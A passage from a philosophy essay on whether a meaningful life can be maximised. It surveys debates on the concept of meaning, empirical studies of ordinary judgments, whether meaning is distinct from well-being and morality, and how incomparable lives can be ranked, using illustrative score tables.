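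Calhoun thinks that theorists of meaning have none of this. They don't share a stock of verdicts. She expects that most people would want a theory before they said whether a life becomes more meaningful through doing jigsaw puzzles, travelling, admiring mountains, reading the classics to improve oneself, or doing public service purely out of duty. If so, their answers can't be used to test the theory.

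Philosophers usually rely on extreme cases, with Einstein and Mother Teresa at one end and someone who counts blades of grass at the other. Calhoun denies that these cases are neutral, because starting with Einstein and Mother Teresa suggests that meaning is about mattering to the wider world. Someone who starts from ordinary family life may see no reason to put them at the top. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans where they find meaning, more mentioned family than anything else. Mother Teresa also suffered a long depression over Christ's silence about her work, which might count against her. A longer list of ordinary activities would be less biased, but philosophers disagree about what belongs on it. Robert Audi, for example, includes activities that please God.

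Theorists of meaning also disagree about who has to accept the judgment that a life is meaningful. Objectivists say it is anyone who can judge value correctly, even if no such person exists. Others say it is a culture, and subjectivists say it is the person whose life is being judged. A hybrid theorist has to satisfy both the ideal judge and the person herself, so both objectivists and subjectivists can object to her view. Finally, people need moral judgments to make fair demands, but nobody has made clear what they need judgments of meaning for.

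Meaning may not meet W. B. Gallie's conditions for an *essentially contested concept*. Gallie introduced this term in the 1950s for concepts such as democracy or a work of art, which people use to praise a complex achievement. Because the achievement has many parts, people can weigh the parts differently and disagree endlessly without anyone misusing the word. Gallie thought they should accept this and treat their rivals' uses as a permanent source of useful criticism. To distinguish a real dispute from confusion, he proposed that all sides must trace their use of the word to an example whose authority they all accept. For democracy, he cited the French Revolution. If Calhoun is right about Einstein and Mother Teresa, theorists of meaning have no such example.

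Calhoun therefore turns to the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argued that disputes about the rule of law are about one concept because everyone is trying to solve the same problem of how laws can rule rather than people. She proposes that "meaningful" also refers to whatever solves a problem, in this case the problem of having something to say in favour of having a life at all, or of having a life with the contents it has. The first half of this problem is close to Weinberg's question about the point of leading a life. Calhoun leaves open whether one has to say it to oneself, God, an ideal observer or one's community.

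Calhoun thinks this problem comes up in at least five ways. People may feel that their existence is unearned luck and wonder what they have to show for it. They may worry that nothing of them will remain after they die, or that they are wasting their limited time. They may struggle to see how the different parts of their lives fit together, or whether what they do makes sense to the people around them. A theory can answer one of these worries well without addressing the others, so Calhoun thinks "meaningful" has several related senses. Theorists who accuse each other of changing the subject have often been working on different worries.

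Calhoun's diagnosis explains the disagreements well, though she may exaggerate how little theorists share. Few of them think the experience machine offers a meaningful life. But agreement about extreme cases shows only that they are discussing roughly the same topic, and people choosing a career have to compare lives that are much more alike than those of Einstein and Sisyphus.

Calhoun's positive proposal is less convincing, because many things can be said on behalf of a life. "I enjoyed almost every minute" is one of them, and it is a fairly good reply to the worry about wasted time. If that is enough, even a life in the experience machine can be meaningful. Calhoun could call it a poor reply, but she would then need a standard for good replies, and objectivists and subjectivists would disagree about that standard just as they now disagree about meaning. She accepts that a theory of meaningful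 lives might pick out the same features as a theory of excellent lives, and counts it as a theory of meaning because of the problem it addresses. This may be a fair way to decide which theories belong in the debate, but it doesn't identify a quantity to maximise. Having something to say seems more like passing a test than getting a high score, and a life can answer one of the five worries well and another badly. A novelist who neglects her family for her books may have a good answer to the worry about oblivion but struggle to explain herself to the people around her.

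### What ordinary people seem to mean

Philosophers might disagree about which lives are meaningful because their theories have influenced their judgments, so it is useful to study how other people use the word. *The Ordinary Concept of a Meaningful Life* (Prinzing, De Freitas and Fredrickson, 2021) reports six experiments, with 2,539 participants in all, on how people judge whether someone else's life is meaningful. The experiments tested whether the judgment depends on how the person feels, such as whether she is interested and fulfilled, or on objective facts, such as her effects on others.

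In the first two experiments, both contributed independently. In the next two, participants thought that positive feelings made a life more meaningful even when they came from something senseless, such as copying out the dictionary by hand. In the last two, participants did not think people who did morally bad things had meaningful lives, however fulfilled those people felt.

None of the main theories fits these results neatly. A pure objectivist would say that the dictionary-copier's enjoyment adds no meaning to his life, and a pure subjectivist would have to say that the villain's fulfilment adds some to his. Wolf's hybrid view fits the judgement about the villain but not the one about the copier, because on that view enjoying a worthless task adds no meaning. The participants come closer to treating feeling and value as two separate sources of meaning, though wickedness can cancel what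 feeling adds.

But they may not all have had the same concept. If half of a group used "meaningful" to mean "fulfilling" and the other half used it to mean "beneficial", the group's average ratings would also rise with both fulfilment and benefit. Average ratings alone therefore can't show whether people share one concept that includes both or use two separate concepts. There is some evidence that people can distinguish different senses when asked to. Martela and Steger (2023) showed 241 participants short descriptions that stressed significance, purpose or coherence, the three components that many psychologists distinguish, and report that people could tell them apart.

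*What Makes Life Meaningful?* (Berendsen, Dur and Kesternich, 2026) reports a Dutch survey in which 2,608 working-age adults each rated three fictional forty-year-olds on how meaningful their lives were and how happy they were. The researchers randomly varied each fictional person's gender, income, job sector and dedication to work, and whether they had a partner and children. Having children raised the ratings for meaning but not for happiness, while a higher income did the reverse. Having a partner raised both, but happiness more. People working in healthcare or education were rated as having much more meaningful lives than those in industry, but as not much happier. The respondents clearly didn't treat "meaningful" and "happy" as synonyms, which supports the distinction most philosophers draw between them.

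But their ratings of meaning often depended on their own circumstances. Compared with childless respondents, parents thought children added more meaning, and people who were strongly motivated at work gave motivation more weight. Ratings of happiness showed no such pattern. Women also thought children added less meaning to men's lives than men themselves thought. Parents may know something about children that other people don't, and respondents didn't always favour their own kind of life. Finance workers, for example, agreed that finance offers less meaning than almost any other sector. Still, anyone who wanted to derive the correct weights from public opinion would first have to decide whose opinion to use.

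### Three lives and four senses

An example with invented scores shows how much a life's rating depends on which sense of "meaningful" is used and how the senses are weighted. A vaccine researcher saves many lives, but she drifted into the work after several false starts and finds it tedious. A stonemason repairs the cathedral where his father and grandfather worked. A mountaineer has organised her whole life around climbing the highest peak on every continent, and she loves it. Each life gets a score out of ten for purpose (how strongly a serious aim directs it), contribution (how much good it does others), intelligibility (how well its parts fit together) and fulfilment (how satisfying the person finds it).

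| Life | Purpose | Contribution | Intelligibility | Fulfilment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 6 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 22 |
| Stonemason | 5 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 25 |
| Mountaineer | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 24 |

If "meaningful" means contributing, the researcher's life is the most meaningful. If it means making sense, the stonemason's is, and if it means having a purpose or feeling fulfilled, the mountaineer's is. If we treat meaning as a cluster of these properties and add the scores with equal weights, the stonemason comes first. If contribution counts double, the totals become 31 for the researcher, 29 for the stonemason and 26 for the mountaineer. If purpose counts double instead, they become 28, 30 and 33, and the mountaineer comes first. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, even when the facts about the three lives stay the same. Equal weights aren't neutral, because the size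 of a point is arbitrary. Marking contribution out of twenty instead of ten would double its weight.

The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. Someone who agrees with Wolf might look only at contribution and fulfilment. Adding the two puts the researcher ahead of the stonemason by 13 to 11. But if meaning requires both, it might be better to use the lower of each person's two scores, which is 4 for both people.

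How a maximiser should respond depends on how the word is unclear. A word is *vague* if it has borderline cases, as "tall" does. This does little harm, because one can pick out the tallest of three people without knowing how tall a person must be to count as tall. In the example, such vagueness might mean that each score could be a point too high or too low. The stonemason's lead over the mountaineer on equal weights would then be unreliable, but the researcher would still come first for contribution. Vagueness in the comparison itself is harder to deal with.

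A word is *ambiguous* if it has more than one sense. Which of two cities is larger, for example, may depend on whether we mean area or population, and nobody needs to find out which is the real size. If "meaningful" is like this, the maximiser only has to say which column she means, and the two friends who gave different career advice weren't disagreeing. She can't pick the wrong sense, but calling a life the most meaningful isn't enough to recommend it, because she still has to explain why we should care about that column rather than another.

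A word can instead be *contested*, as "great" is when critics argue about which novel is the greatest. They think they are using the word in the same sense, and each thinks the others have missed something. If "meaningful" is contested, then choosing a column or a set of weights is a substantive judgment that could be wrong. A maximiser who settled on contribution just to have something to measure might spend her life increasing only part of what she wanted.

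One way to tell whether a word is ambiguous or contested is to ban it and see whether any disagreement is left. If Thomas talked only about explaining lives and Metz only about a kind of value in them, they would have much less to argue about. But Wolf and Metz would still disagree about whether Mother Teresa's charity work, had it bored her, would have given her life something worth having for its own sake. So "meaningful" seems to be ambiguous between making sense and having a certain kind of value, and contested when people use it for the value. Someone who wants to maximise meaning can deal with the ambiguity by saying which sense she intends, but she has to argue for her view of the value.

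Some comparisons can be made without settling that argument. Suppose the string-collector scores 3 for purpose, 1 for contribution, 4 for intelligibility and 6 for fulfilment. The stonemason scores higher on all four, so the stonemason's life is more meaningful in every one of these senses and on any set of weights. Someone who could live either life can rule out collecting string without knowing exactly what "meaningful" means, though this won't help her choose between the cathedral, the laboratory and the mountains.

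## Does meaning add anything to well-being and morality?

Fulfilment and contribution are two things people may mean when they call a life meaningful. Most theories of well-being already cover fulfilment, and helping other people is a large part of morality. Someone who scores lives for well-being and moral worth, and then adds a score for meaning, may therefore be counting the same goods twice.

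Counting the same good twice can change a decision. Suppose a teacher rates two jobs for enjoyment and achievement, and takes her well-being to be the sum. The village school scores 7 for enjoyment and 3 for achievement, and the city school scores 4 and 5, so the village school leads by 10 to 9. She then decides that meaning matters too. If by "meaning" she just means achievement, she adds another 3 to the village school and another 5 to the city school, and the city school now leads by 14 to 13, although she has learned nothing new about either job. But if meaning is a separate good, she was wrong to leave it out of her first calculation.

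### Kershnar's challenge to Metz

Metz's theory is that a person's life gains meaning when she directs her reason towards what is fundamental in human life, which is whatever explains much of the rest. Loving someone for her character counts, for example, because her character explains much of how she lives. Kershnar, in *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life*, can't see what kind of value this theory describes. He compares it with two familiar kinds: *intrinsic value*, which a thing has because of its own internal features, and *objective-list goods*, such as knowledge and virtue, which make a person's life go better whether or not she enjoys or wants them. If meaning is neither of these, Kershnar thinks it looks like a collection of loosely related things, and Metz has to explain why anyone should value it. If it is one of them, Metz has to show that his theory improves on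 existing ones.

Metz (2014), in *Meaning as a Distinct and Fundamental Value*, replies that meaning is neither. He argues that it isn't intrinsic value because it can depend on things outside a person's life. For example, digging a ditch to help one's community seems more meaningful if the ditch does help. In a rejoinder, *Meaning in Life Does Not Exist and Would Not Focus on Rationality*, Kershnar imagines two identical diggers. One's ditch helps people, while the other's creates a swamp and a new type of malaria, which birds carry to another continent. Kershnar doesn't believe that such luck could make one digger's life more meaningful than the other's. The malaria example is slightly unfair, since Metz has foreseeable consequences in mind. But Metz also thinks that a ditch that was likely to help and didn't is less meaningful than one that did, and that difference is also a matter of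 luck.

Metz uses two cases of sacrifice to argue that meaning isn't an objective-list good either. A professor volunteers to be head of department, with its dull meetings and paperwork, so that his colleagues can do more worthwhile things. Another person gives up his seat in a lifeboat and dies so that someone else can live. Both seem to gain meaning by giving up objective goods as well as pleasant ones. Metz also distinguishes meaning, which can be worth dying for, from well-being, which makes a life worth continuing.

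Kershnar answers that these choices make the volunteers' lives worse in every way, and that this is why we admire the volunteers. He argues that even if they gain something, it could be virtue, an objective-list good that their losses outweigh. A brave officer killed in war likewise gains virtue but loses more.

Kershnar makes a good point about virtue, but it stretches the idea of well-being. If giving up the seat was good for the man who drowned, then well-being includes things that have little to do with his self-interest. If we use "well-being" for everything worth having in one's own life, meaning is part of it almost by definition. If we use the term more narrowly, Metz's lifeboat is a real counterexample. This part of the dispute is largely about what counts as well-being, and the teacher avoids double counting as long as she counts each good only once, either as part of well-being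 or separately.

The lifeboat example also doesn't separate meaning from moral worth, because people can have moral reasons to risk their lives. Even if one argument showed that meaning isn't well-being and another showed that it isn't moral worth, "meaningful" could still sometimes refer to well-being and sometimes to moral worth.

### Woodard's dilemma

Woodard (2017), in *What Good is Meaning in Life?*, raises that possibility and gives a more general reason for doubt. He says most philosophers in the field claim that meaning is a final value and that it doesn't reduce to any other final value or combination of them. He thinks both claims are hard to defend at once because of a question about how little meaning a life can have.

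In ordinary speech, no life is less meaningful than a meaningless one. Well-being and moral worth have no such minimum, because a miserable life could always contain more suffering and a wicked one more cruelty. If meaning stops at zero, then, it must be distinct from both. But Woodard finds no other final value that stops at zero. Things can always become more unjust or uglier. Even autonomy, which might seem to have a minimum, can get worse as other people add more manipulation and deception. Mattering does stop at zero. Good and bad things can both matter, as a cure and a famine do, and nothing matters less than something that doesn't matter at all. But mattering isn't a value of its own, because things matter only through their other value or disvalue. If meaning works the same way, it is distinct from well-being and moral worth but doesn't look like a final value.

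The alternative is to allow meaning to be negative. Metz thinks that oversleeping leaves the meaning in a life unchanged, while blowing up the Sphinx for fun reduces it. Stephen Campbell and Sven Nyholm argue for a similar concept, *anti-meaning*. Meaning would then be like other final values, but it would lose the feature that set it apart from them. Woodard adds that the examples don't seem to need the new concept. One of Metz's examples is an artist who kills innocent people and paints with their blood to make a statement about the value of human life. It isn't obvious that we have to mention meaning to explain what is wrong with him.

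Woodard presents this as a challenge to the usual view, not a refutation, and both sides can reply. Someone who thinks meaning stops at zero could use a comparison from Matheson (2015). *Fundamentality and Extradimensional Final Value* likens meaning to depth in a solid, an extra dimension along which a life can have value. Depth is a separate dimension even though nothing has negative depth. The comparison shows that a value with no negative side is coherent, but it doesn't give a second example of one. Someone who accepts negative meaning can point out that ugliness and injustice can both get worse without limit, yet nobody confuses them. If meaning shares a structure with other values, that removes one argument that it is distinct from them, but it doesn't show that they are the same. The greater difficulty for a defender of negative meaning is to find an act that makes a life less meaningful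 without being bad in some more familiar way. Neither the Sphinx nor the artist provides such a case.

Woodard suggests keeping meaning distinct from well-being and morality but giving up the claim that it is a final value. Meaning would then be good only for what it causes. People are more likely to find an activity meaningful when it is, and that feeling can sustain their motivation and make hard work satisfying. He thinks jokes are similar. People can be wrong about what is funny, but they are more likely to laugh at something that is, and we can explain the value of a joke's being funny by the value of people finding it funny.

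To test whether meaning is good for its own sake, Woodard imagines two torturers who commit the same acts with the same effects. Eugene simply does as he is told. Frederick obeys only because the work fits his project of researching and practising the methods of the Spanish Inquisition, and he reads obscure history books late into the night to keep up his sense of purpose. Woodard assumes that Frederick's torturing is more meaningful because it is part of a complex activity that takes planning and effort. If meaning were good for its own sake, this should count for something in Frederick's favour, but Woodard can't see that it does.

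Woodard is probably right about Frederick, but the case does little to settle whether meaning is good for its own sake. Suppose Frederick enjoyed torturing people and Eugene didn't. Many of us would deny that the enjoyment made anything better, and we could still think pleasure is normally good for its own sake. Meaning could likewise be good for its own sake except where it comes from cruelty. Other philosophers will say that torture can't be meaningful. Woodard replies that if an activity has to be good in other ways before it can be meaningful, it is hard to see how meaning differs from virtue or well-being. That is a fair reply to them, but it doesn't answer someone who grants that Frederick's work is meaningful and denies that its meaning is good.

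Woodard's proposal also has an awkward consequence. If Semmelweis had no sense that his life was meaningful, its meaning could not benefit him in the way Woodard describes, while the cult member had all the motivation and satisfaction that a sense of purpose brings. Woodard could plausibly say that the value of Semmelweis's life lies in the patients he saved, but this explains its value without mentioning meaning.

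### Hammerton's case for reduction, and his way out

In *Well-Being and Meaning in Life*, Hammerton sets out a detailed case that meaning and well-being are the same thing, though he doesn't hold this view and answers it in the second half of the paper. The case starts from how similar the theories are. Both fields include philosophers who appeal to pleasure, satisfied desires or satisfaction with life, and others who appeal to love, knowledge, beauty and achievement. The simplest explanation would be that they are all studying the same thing.

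One way to resist is to divide the goods between well-being and meaning. Aaron Smuts suggests that well-being covers pleasant experience, while meaning covers things such as real achievement, which people would miss out on in the experience machine. Hammerton replies with a case in which scientists kidnap you while you sleep and put you in the machine. You go on having exactly the experiences you would have had anyway, while your family grieves for you. If well-being were only a matter of experience, the kidnapping would not have made your life go worse for you, which Hammerton finds implausible.

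Van Gogh's posthumous fame and the patriot who dies for her country's independence are meant to show that a life can gain meaning without gaining well-being. Hammerton answers that several theories of well-being can count both as gains in well-being. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, and Van Gogh wanted people to appreciate his paintings, then their later appreciation was good for him. It can also count as good for him on a theory that lists achievement as a good. The patriot may want independence more than anything a longer life could give her, or she may gain well-being through moral excellence. She might still lose more well-being than she gains, but she also loses the chance to do many other meaningful things.

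These replies show that the examples don't separate meaning from well-being on every theory, but they also commit us to saying that Van Gogh's life went better for him because of exhibitions that opened after his death. Kershnar rejects posthumous meaning as well, arguing that there is no time at which Van Gogh's life could have acquired it. If he is right, Van Gogh gained neither meaning nor well-being from the exhibitions, so the case can't separate the two.

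Hammerton himself thinks that meaning and well-being come from the same goods but depend on them differently. He proposes that meaning depends only on the quantity of these goods, while well-being also depends on how well balanced they are, an idea he takes from Thomas Hurka. Suppose one life has 5 units of knowledge and 5 of love, and another has 3 of knowledge and 8 of love. The second life is more meaningful, by 11 units to 10. But if its imbalance reduces well-being by 1.5 units, the first life is better for the person living it, by 10 to 9.5.

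This fits some real lives well. Charles Darwin told one of his daughters that if he had his life again he would read a few lines of poetry every day, while Hastings Rashdall thought nobody would wish Darwin had spent less time on science. Hammerton thinks Darwin was right about well-being and Rashdall about meaning. The proposal also explains why a heroic death seems to add more to meaning than to well-being. Such a death gives the patriot a large amount of one or two goods but a less varied life.

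It is less clear that people mean the quantity of goods in a life when they talk about its meaning. Hammerton connects quantity with making a mark on the world, but a recluse could know and appreciate a great deal without making one. His proposal also doesn't remove the risk of double counting. If someone adds the two scores, the lopsided life wins by 20.5 to 20, because the sum counts every unit of knowledge and love twice and the imbalance only once. Hammerton thinks people feel two separate pulls here, and they may. But a person who gives weight to both is deciding how much balance matters to her, not discovering a good that her measure of well-being left out.

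### Reasons of love

Wolf thinks that philosophers tend to sort people's reasons for acting into self-interest and morality, and so overlook many of the reasons that matter most. She acts out of love when she visits her brother in hospital, or stays up all night sewing a Halloween costume for her daughter. She doesn't believe that doing so is best for her or that duty requires it. In her view, people's lives gain meaning when they act on such *reasons of love* and what they love is worth loving.

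A critic could explain Wolf's examples by saying that we have special duties to our families, or that close relationships are part of our well-being. A duty to visit her brother in the hospital is plausible, but Wolf wouldn't wrong her daughter by sewing a plainer costume. And although a good relationship with her daughter benefits Wolf, that benefit isn't why she is still sewing at three in the morning. Her examples make a good case for reasons that are neither self-interested nor moral. They don't establish that meaning is a third quantity alongside well-being and moral worth, because she visits her brother for his sake, not for the meaning the visit adds to her life.

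Višak (2017), in *Understanding "Meaning of life" in terms of reasons for action*, proposes, as Woodard summarises it, that talk of meaning in life is another way of talking about normative reasons, the considerations that count in favour of doing something. Calling medical research meaningful would roughly mean that there is reason to do it. This proposal avoids Woodard's dilemma because it leaves open how reasons relate to value, so Višak doesn't have to treat meaning as a final value or as distinct from other final values. Her idea is close to what other philosophers think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is common to hold that meaning is either good for its own sake or something that provides a basic reason for action.

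The translation has to be selective, since we have reason to floss and to pay parking fines, but neither adds much meaning to a life. We could limit it to reasons of a certain strength or kind, but we may need to appeal to love, achievement and other familiar goods to pick out the right ones. Either way, once someone deciding whether to take a job has weighed every reason for taking it, the job's being meaningful can't be one more reason, because calling it meaningful only restates reasons she has already weighed.

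Symons argues in *Meaningfulness and kinds of normative reasons* that meaning can't be reduced to morality or self-interest because people have to choose between the two. He imagines a pill that would make you always act as morality requires and another that would make you always act for your own well-being. You could take either pill, both or neither, and he thinks deciding whether morality or well-being is more important isn't itself a purely moral or self-interested matter. He also gives the real example of Józef and Wiktoria Ulma, who hid Jewish families in occupied Poland, knowing the danger to their own children. German troops murdered the couple, all six of their children and the people they were hiding. Symons thinks conventional ideas of prudence and morality can't capture the value of what the Ulmas did. In his view, a person's ranking of different kinds of value is her judgment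 of what is most meaningful.

Symons may be right that people make judgments about how to weigh several goods, but such a judgment isn't another good. A judge who weighs the evidence and reaches a verdict can't add the verdict to the evidence. His account also gives strange results. He compares a successful opera singer who has never wondered what the point of it all is with the singer's brother, who has thought about it and devoted himself to the fan club of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Symons concludes that the fan's life is more meaningful. Reflection may add something to a life, but it is hard to believe it adds so much.

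### Can pleasure add meaning?

If pleasure contributes to well-being but never to meaning, then well-being and meaning can't be quite the same. Metz defines meaning partly in terms of ends beyond one's own pleasure, and Robert Nozick doubted that devoting a life to maximising one's pleasures would make it meaningful. In Hammerton's supporting example, two people spend their lives alone on the sofa with junk food and old sitcoms, and one enjoys it slightly more. Her life seems to go slightly better for her, but it doesn't seem any more meaningful. As Hammerton notes, this would separate meaning only from pleasure, and meaning could still be identical to the rest of well-being.

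Matheson (2022), in *Meaning in the Pursuit of Pleasure*, thinks that the usual view is too narrow. He understands meaning as the best sort of pursuit that people can adopt in life, which can take many forms and come in different amounts. His argument has two premises:

1. If some ways of pursuing a thing are examples of the best sort of pursuit, then meaning can be found in pursuing it.
2. Some ways of pursuing pleasure are examples of the best sort of pursuit.

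Matheson supports the second premise with cases. A public defender spends her rare free days planning, cooking and savouring superb meals for herself. A woman hosts parties with great ingenuity, mainly because she enjoys them. A shift worker who sleeps badly spends months studying sleep science and inventing aids that greatly improve her sleep. Matheson compares them with someone pursuing knowledge or art. Those pursuits aren't always meaningful either, as when an engineering professor spends his spare time on a dreadful, imitative detective novel.

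A sceptic will say that the meaning comes from the skill and creativity, not the pleasure. Matheson can largely agree, because his claim is about the pursuit of pleasure. He accepts that meaning isn't a kind of pleasure and that many ways of seeking pleasure are meaningless. His cases show that an activity can be meaningful even though its goal is the person's own enjoyment, but not that the enjoyment itself adds meaning. If a badly chosen wine spoiled one of the public defender's dinners, she would lose some pleasure, but the cooking would hardly become less meaningful. People may ordinarily count more activities as meaningful than either side would, as their judgments about the dictionary-copier suggest.

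Someone who accepts Matheson's view can count the pleasure of the meal towards the cook's well-being and the excellence of her cooking towards the meaning in her life, without counting anything twice. But someone who already counts skill and achievement towards well-being has to remove them from either well-being or meaning.

### What a maximiser should count

The case for meaning as a separate final value is weaker than its popularity among philosophers suggests. The lifeboat example and reasons of love show that people care about more than their self-interest, and the example of the excellent dancer shows that they care about more than duty. But virtue, love, achievement and knowledge together cover most of the examples. Meaning may still be something more than these, so what a maximiser should do depends on whether she thinks it is.

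If "meaningful" only refers to reasons or values that a person can name in other ways, she should drop it from her calculations. The word may still be useful as a reminder, since someone who asks whether her work is meaningful may notice that she has been ignoring her friends or her talents. But once she has counted those, she shouldn't add meaning as well. On Woodard's instrumental view, meaning is also not a final good, but its effects still matter. A manager who expects meaningful work to keep her staff motivated should count that motivation and its effects.

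If meaning is part of well-being, the teacher choosing between two schools should count it only there, which means keeping her original totals and taking the village job. She might decide that she had underrated achievement and raise its weight, but she should do so openly, because adding a second column for meaning has the same effect without requiring her to defend the change.

If meaning is a separate good, the teacher needs to know how much well-being to give up for a given gain in meaning. Kershnar complains that philosophers have some idea how to weigh knowledge against pleasure by comparing imagined lives, but far less idea how to weigh knowledge against meaning. Metz doubts that there are firm principles, but as a rule of thumb he recommends a life with a decent amount of pleasure, objective well-being and meaning over one with a great deal of only one of them. That is sensible, but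 it doesn't tell the teacher which job to take. She would have to compare what meaning adds at each school beyond her enjoyment, her achievements and the good she does her pupils, and she may find it hard to say what that is.

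## Can any two lives be ranked by how meaningful they are?

Even someone who cares only about meaning, and has settled what she means by it, may be unable to say which of two lives is more meaningful. Baumann (2015), in *Meaningful and More Meaningful*, asks whether Picasso's life was more meaningful than Euclid's, and suspects that the question rests on a misunderstanding. He recommends giving up the idea of maximising meaning. But a weaker kind of maximising doesn't require ranking Picasso's life against Euclid's.

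### Optimal and maximal options

A ranking is *complete* if, for any two options, it puts one above the other or makes them equal. Height gives a complete ranking of people. A *partial* ranking leaves some pairs unranked. Ancestry, for example, puts a grandmother above her granddaughter but doesn't rank two cousins, even as equals.

The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, observes that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging their options. He therefore distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* option, which meets the weaker standard that no available option is better. Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, formally defines the maximal options in a set S as all those x in S such that no y in S is better than x.

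An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. Every optimal option is therefore maximal. In a complete ranking, which compares every pair of options, every maximal option is also optimal. In a partial ranking there may be several maximal options and no optimal one. In the old story, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. It only needed a maximal option, and both haystacks were maximal, since neither was worse than the other and both were better than starving.

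A person choosing from a finite list of lives can always find a maximal one, meaning one with nothing better on the list, provided the ranking has no cycles. She can start with any life and keep moving to a better one until there is none. Without cycles she never returns to a life she has left, so on a finite list she must eventually stop.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a young woman could become a doctor who runs a rural clinic for thirty years, or a novelist who writes several books that people go on reading. After thinking hard about both lives, she can't say that either is more meaningful, so she might conclude that they are equally meaningful.

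Now consider A+, which is the same as A except that she also trains a nurse who keeps the clinic open for a few years after she retires. This adds slightly more meaning. If A and B really tied, the addition should settle the matter, just as a pebble tips a pair of evenly balanced scales. But someone who was torn between medicine and novels is likely to be just as torn after hearing about the nurse. The argument runs as follows:

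1. Neither A nor B is more meaningful than the other.
2. A+ is more meaningful than A.
3. If A and B were equally meaningful, A+ would be more meaningful than B.
4. A+ is not more meaningful than B.
5. So A and B are not equally meaningful.

The philosopher Joseph Raz made this pattern famous in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Andersson and Herlitz report in *Value Incommensurability* that he treated it as the mark of *incommensurable* options, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Baumann's example has the same structure. Picasso's life was more meaningful than a lesser but still accomplished painter's. If Euclid's life were exactly as meaningful as Picasso's, it would also have to be more meaningful than the lesser painter's. Baumann finds that judgment as doubtful as any verdict on Euclid and Picasso.

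Suppose B doesn't beat A+ either, and that all three lives are open to the young woman. A is not maximal, because A+ beats it, but A+ and B both are, because no other available life beats them. Neither is optimal, since neither is at least as meaningful as the other. If optimising were the only way to maximise, she would have no way to choose. By the weaker standard, she may take A+ or B and should turn down A.

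### How to lose meaning without making a bad swap

The weaker standard has a flaw when choices come one after another. Suppose the young woman is offered a clinic post with a nurse to train, which would lead to A+. She gives it up for a publisher's contract, which would lead to B, a life no worse than A+. She then gives up the contract for a different clinic post with nobody to train, which leads to A, a life no worse than B. Neither swap was for a less meaningful life, yet she has ended up with A when she could have had A+.

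She can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has turned down A+, she may still take B but not A. If she can foresee all the offers, she can instead compare whole plans before making any swap, and rule out any plan that ends in A because one that ends in A+ is better.

The first rule has an odd consequence. Another woman who never had the better clinic post, but now has the same choice between B and A, may take A. The first woman may not, although both would go on to live the same life. This seems acceptable, because the rule forbids a sequence of choices that wastes something the first woman could have kept, and doesn't imply that A is less meaningful for her. Sen also allows that a person's preferences may depend on the process of choosing as well as the outcome.

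### Ignorance, vagueness, parity or incomparability?

Philosophers disagree about why A and B are so hard to compare, and made-up scores help show how their explanations differ. Suppose that only two things add meaning to these lives, the good a person does for others and the quality of what she creates. The table adds a fourth life, a hack who steals his plots from better writers. It shows each life's total when good done for others counts for 40 per cent of meaning and when it counts for 60 per cent, with creative work making up the rest.

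| Life | Good done for others | Creative work | Total at 40% | Total at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor (A) | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Doctor who trains a nurse (A+) | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Novelist (B) | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Hack | 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

At both weights, A+ scores higher than A, and the hack's life scores lowest. But the novelist's life scores higher than both versions of the doctor's at 40 per cent and lower than both at 60 per cent. If every weight between 40 and 60 per cent looks reasonable, these scores reproduce the small-improvement case.

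One explanation is *ignorance*. Perhaps there is a correct weight, say 58 per cent, and nobody knows it. Lives would then have a complete ranking, and the young woman would have an optimal option. She should look for more evidence, but she may still pick the less meaningful life by mistake. This explanation also threatens premise 4 of the small-improvement argument, that A+ is not more meaningful than B, because she has noticed only that she can't tell whether it is. Andersson and Herlitz doubt that ignorance is the problem in such cases, because studying the alternatives or asking experts wouldn't settle whether music is a higher art than sculpture. This isn't decisive, since some questions have answers that nobody can find. The more serious difficulty is explaining what could make 58 per cent correct and 57 per cent wrong.

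John Broome thinks the problem is *vagueness*. On his view, "meaningful" permits a range of weights without singling one out, so it is indeterminate whether A is more meaningful than B. He imagines improving the doctor's life in tiny steps until it is clearly more meaningful than the novelist's. The point where it becomes more meaningful is surely blurred. Suppose that below this point there were a zone where it is plainly false that either life is more meaningful. At the zone's blurred upper edge, it would be false that the novelist's life is more meaningful but not quite false that the doctor's is. Broome holds that in such a case the doctor's life simply is more meaningful, which would make the edge sharp. He concludes that there is no such zone, and that the hard cases are all vague ones.

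The argument depends mostly on the principle about lopsided comparisons, which Broome calls the collapsing principle. *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) rejects the principle as dubious. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without it, by arguing that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about these cases. If Broome or Elson is right, more research won't help the young woman, because there is no hidden fact to discover. She could still choose a weight herself, and if she kept to it she would never go from A+ through B to A, because at any fixed weight one of the two swaps loses meaning. At 60 per cent that swap is A+ for B, and at 40 per cent it is B for A.

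Ruth Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that two things can be *on a par*, a relation missing from the usual list. This is different from one being better and from their being equally good. She also has to show that such things aren't simply incomparable. Her argument, applied to the novelist, starts from the hack, whose life is clearly less meaningful than the doctor's. It is hard to believe that a very small improvement in one respect could turn a life we can compare with the doctor's into one we can't. Enough of these improvements would make the hack's life as good as the novelist's, so we must be able to compare the novelist's life with the doctor's too.

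*Parity and Comparability* objects to this part of her case. There is reason to be suspicious, because a series of harmless steps can lead to a false conclusion, as in the ancient paradox where removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Baumann doubts parity for another reason. He isn't sure what it is unless it is a rough sort of equality. Two shelves can be equally long to the nearest centimetre although one is a millimetre longer, and he thinks the lives of Picasso and Euclid, as extraordinarily creative people, are equally meaningful in a similarly coarse way. But shelves also have more exact lengths, whereas Baumann accepts that a finer ranking of lives may leave Euclid with no definite place. Choosing between A and A+ requires such a ranking.

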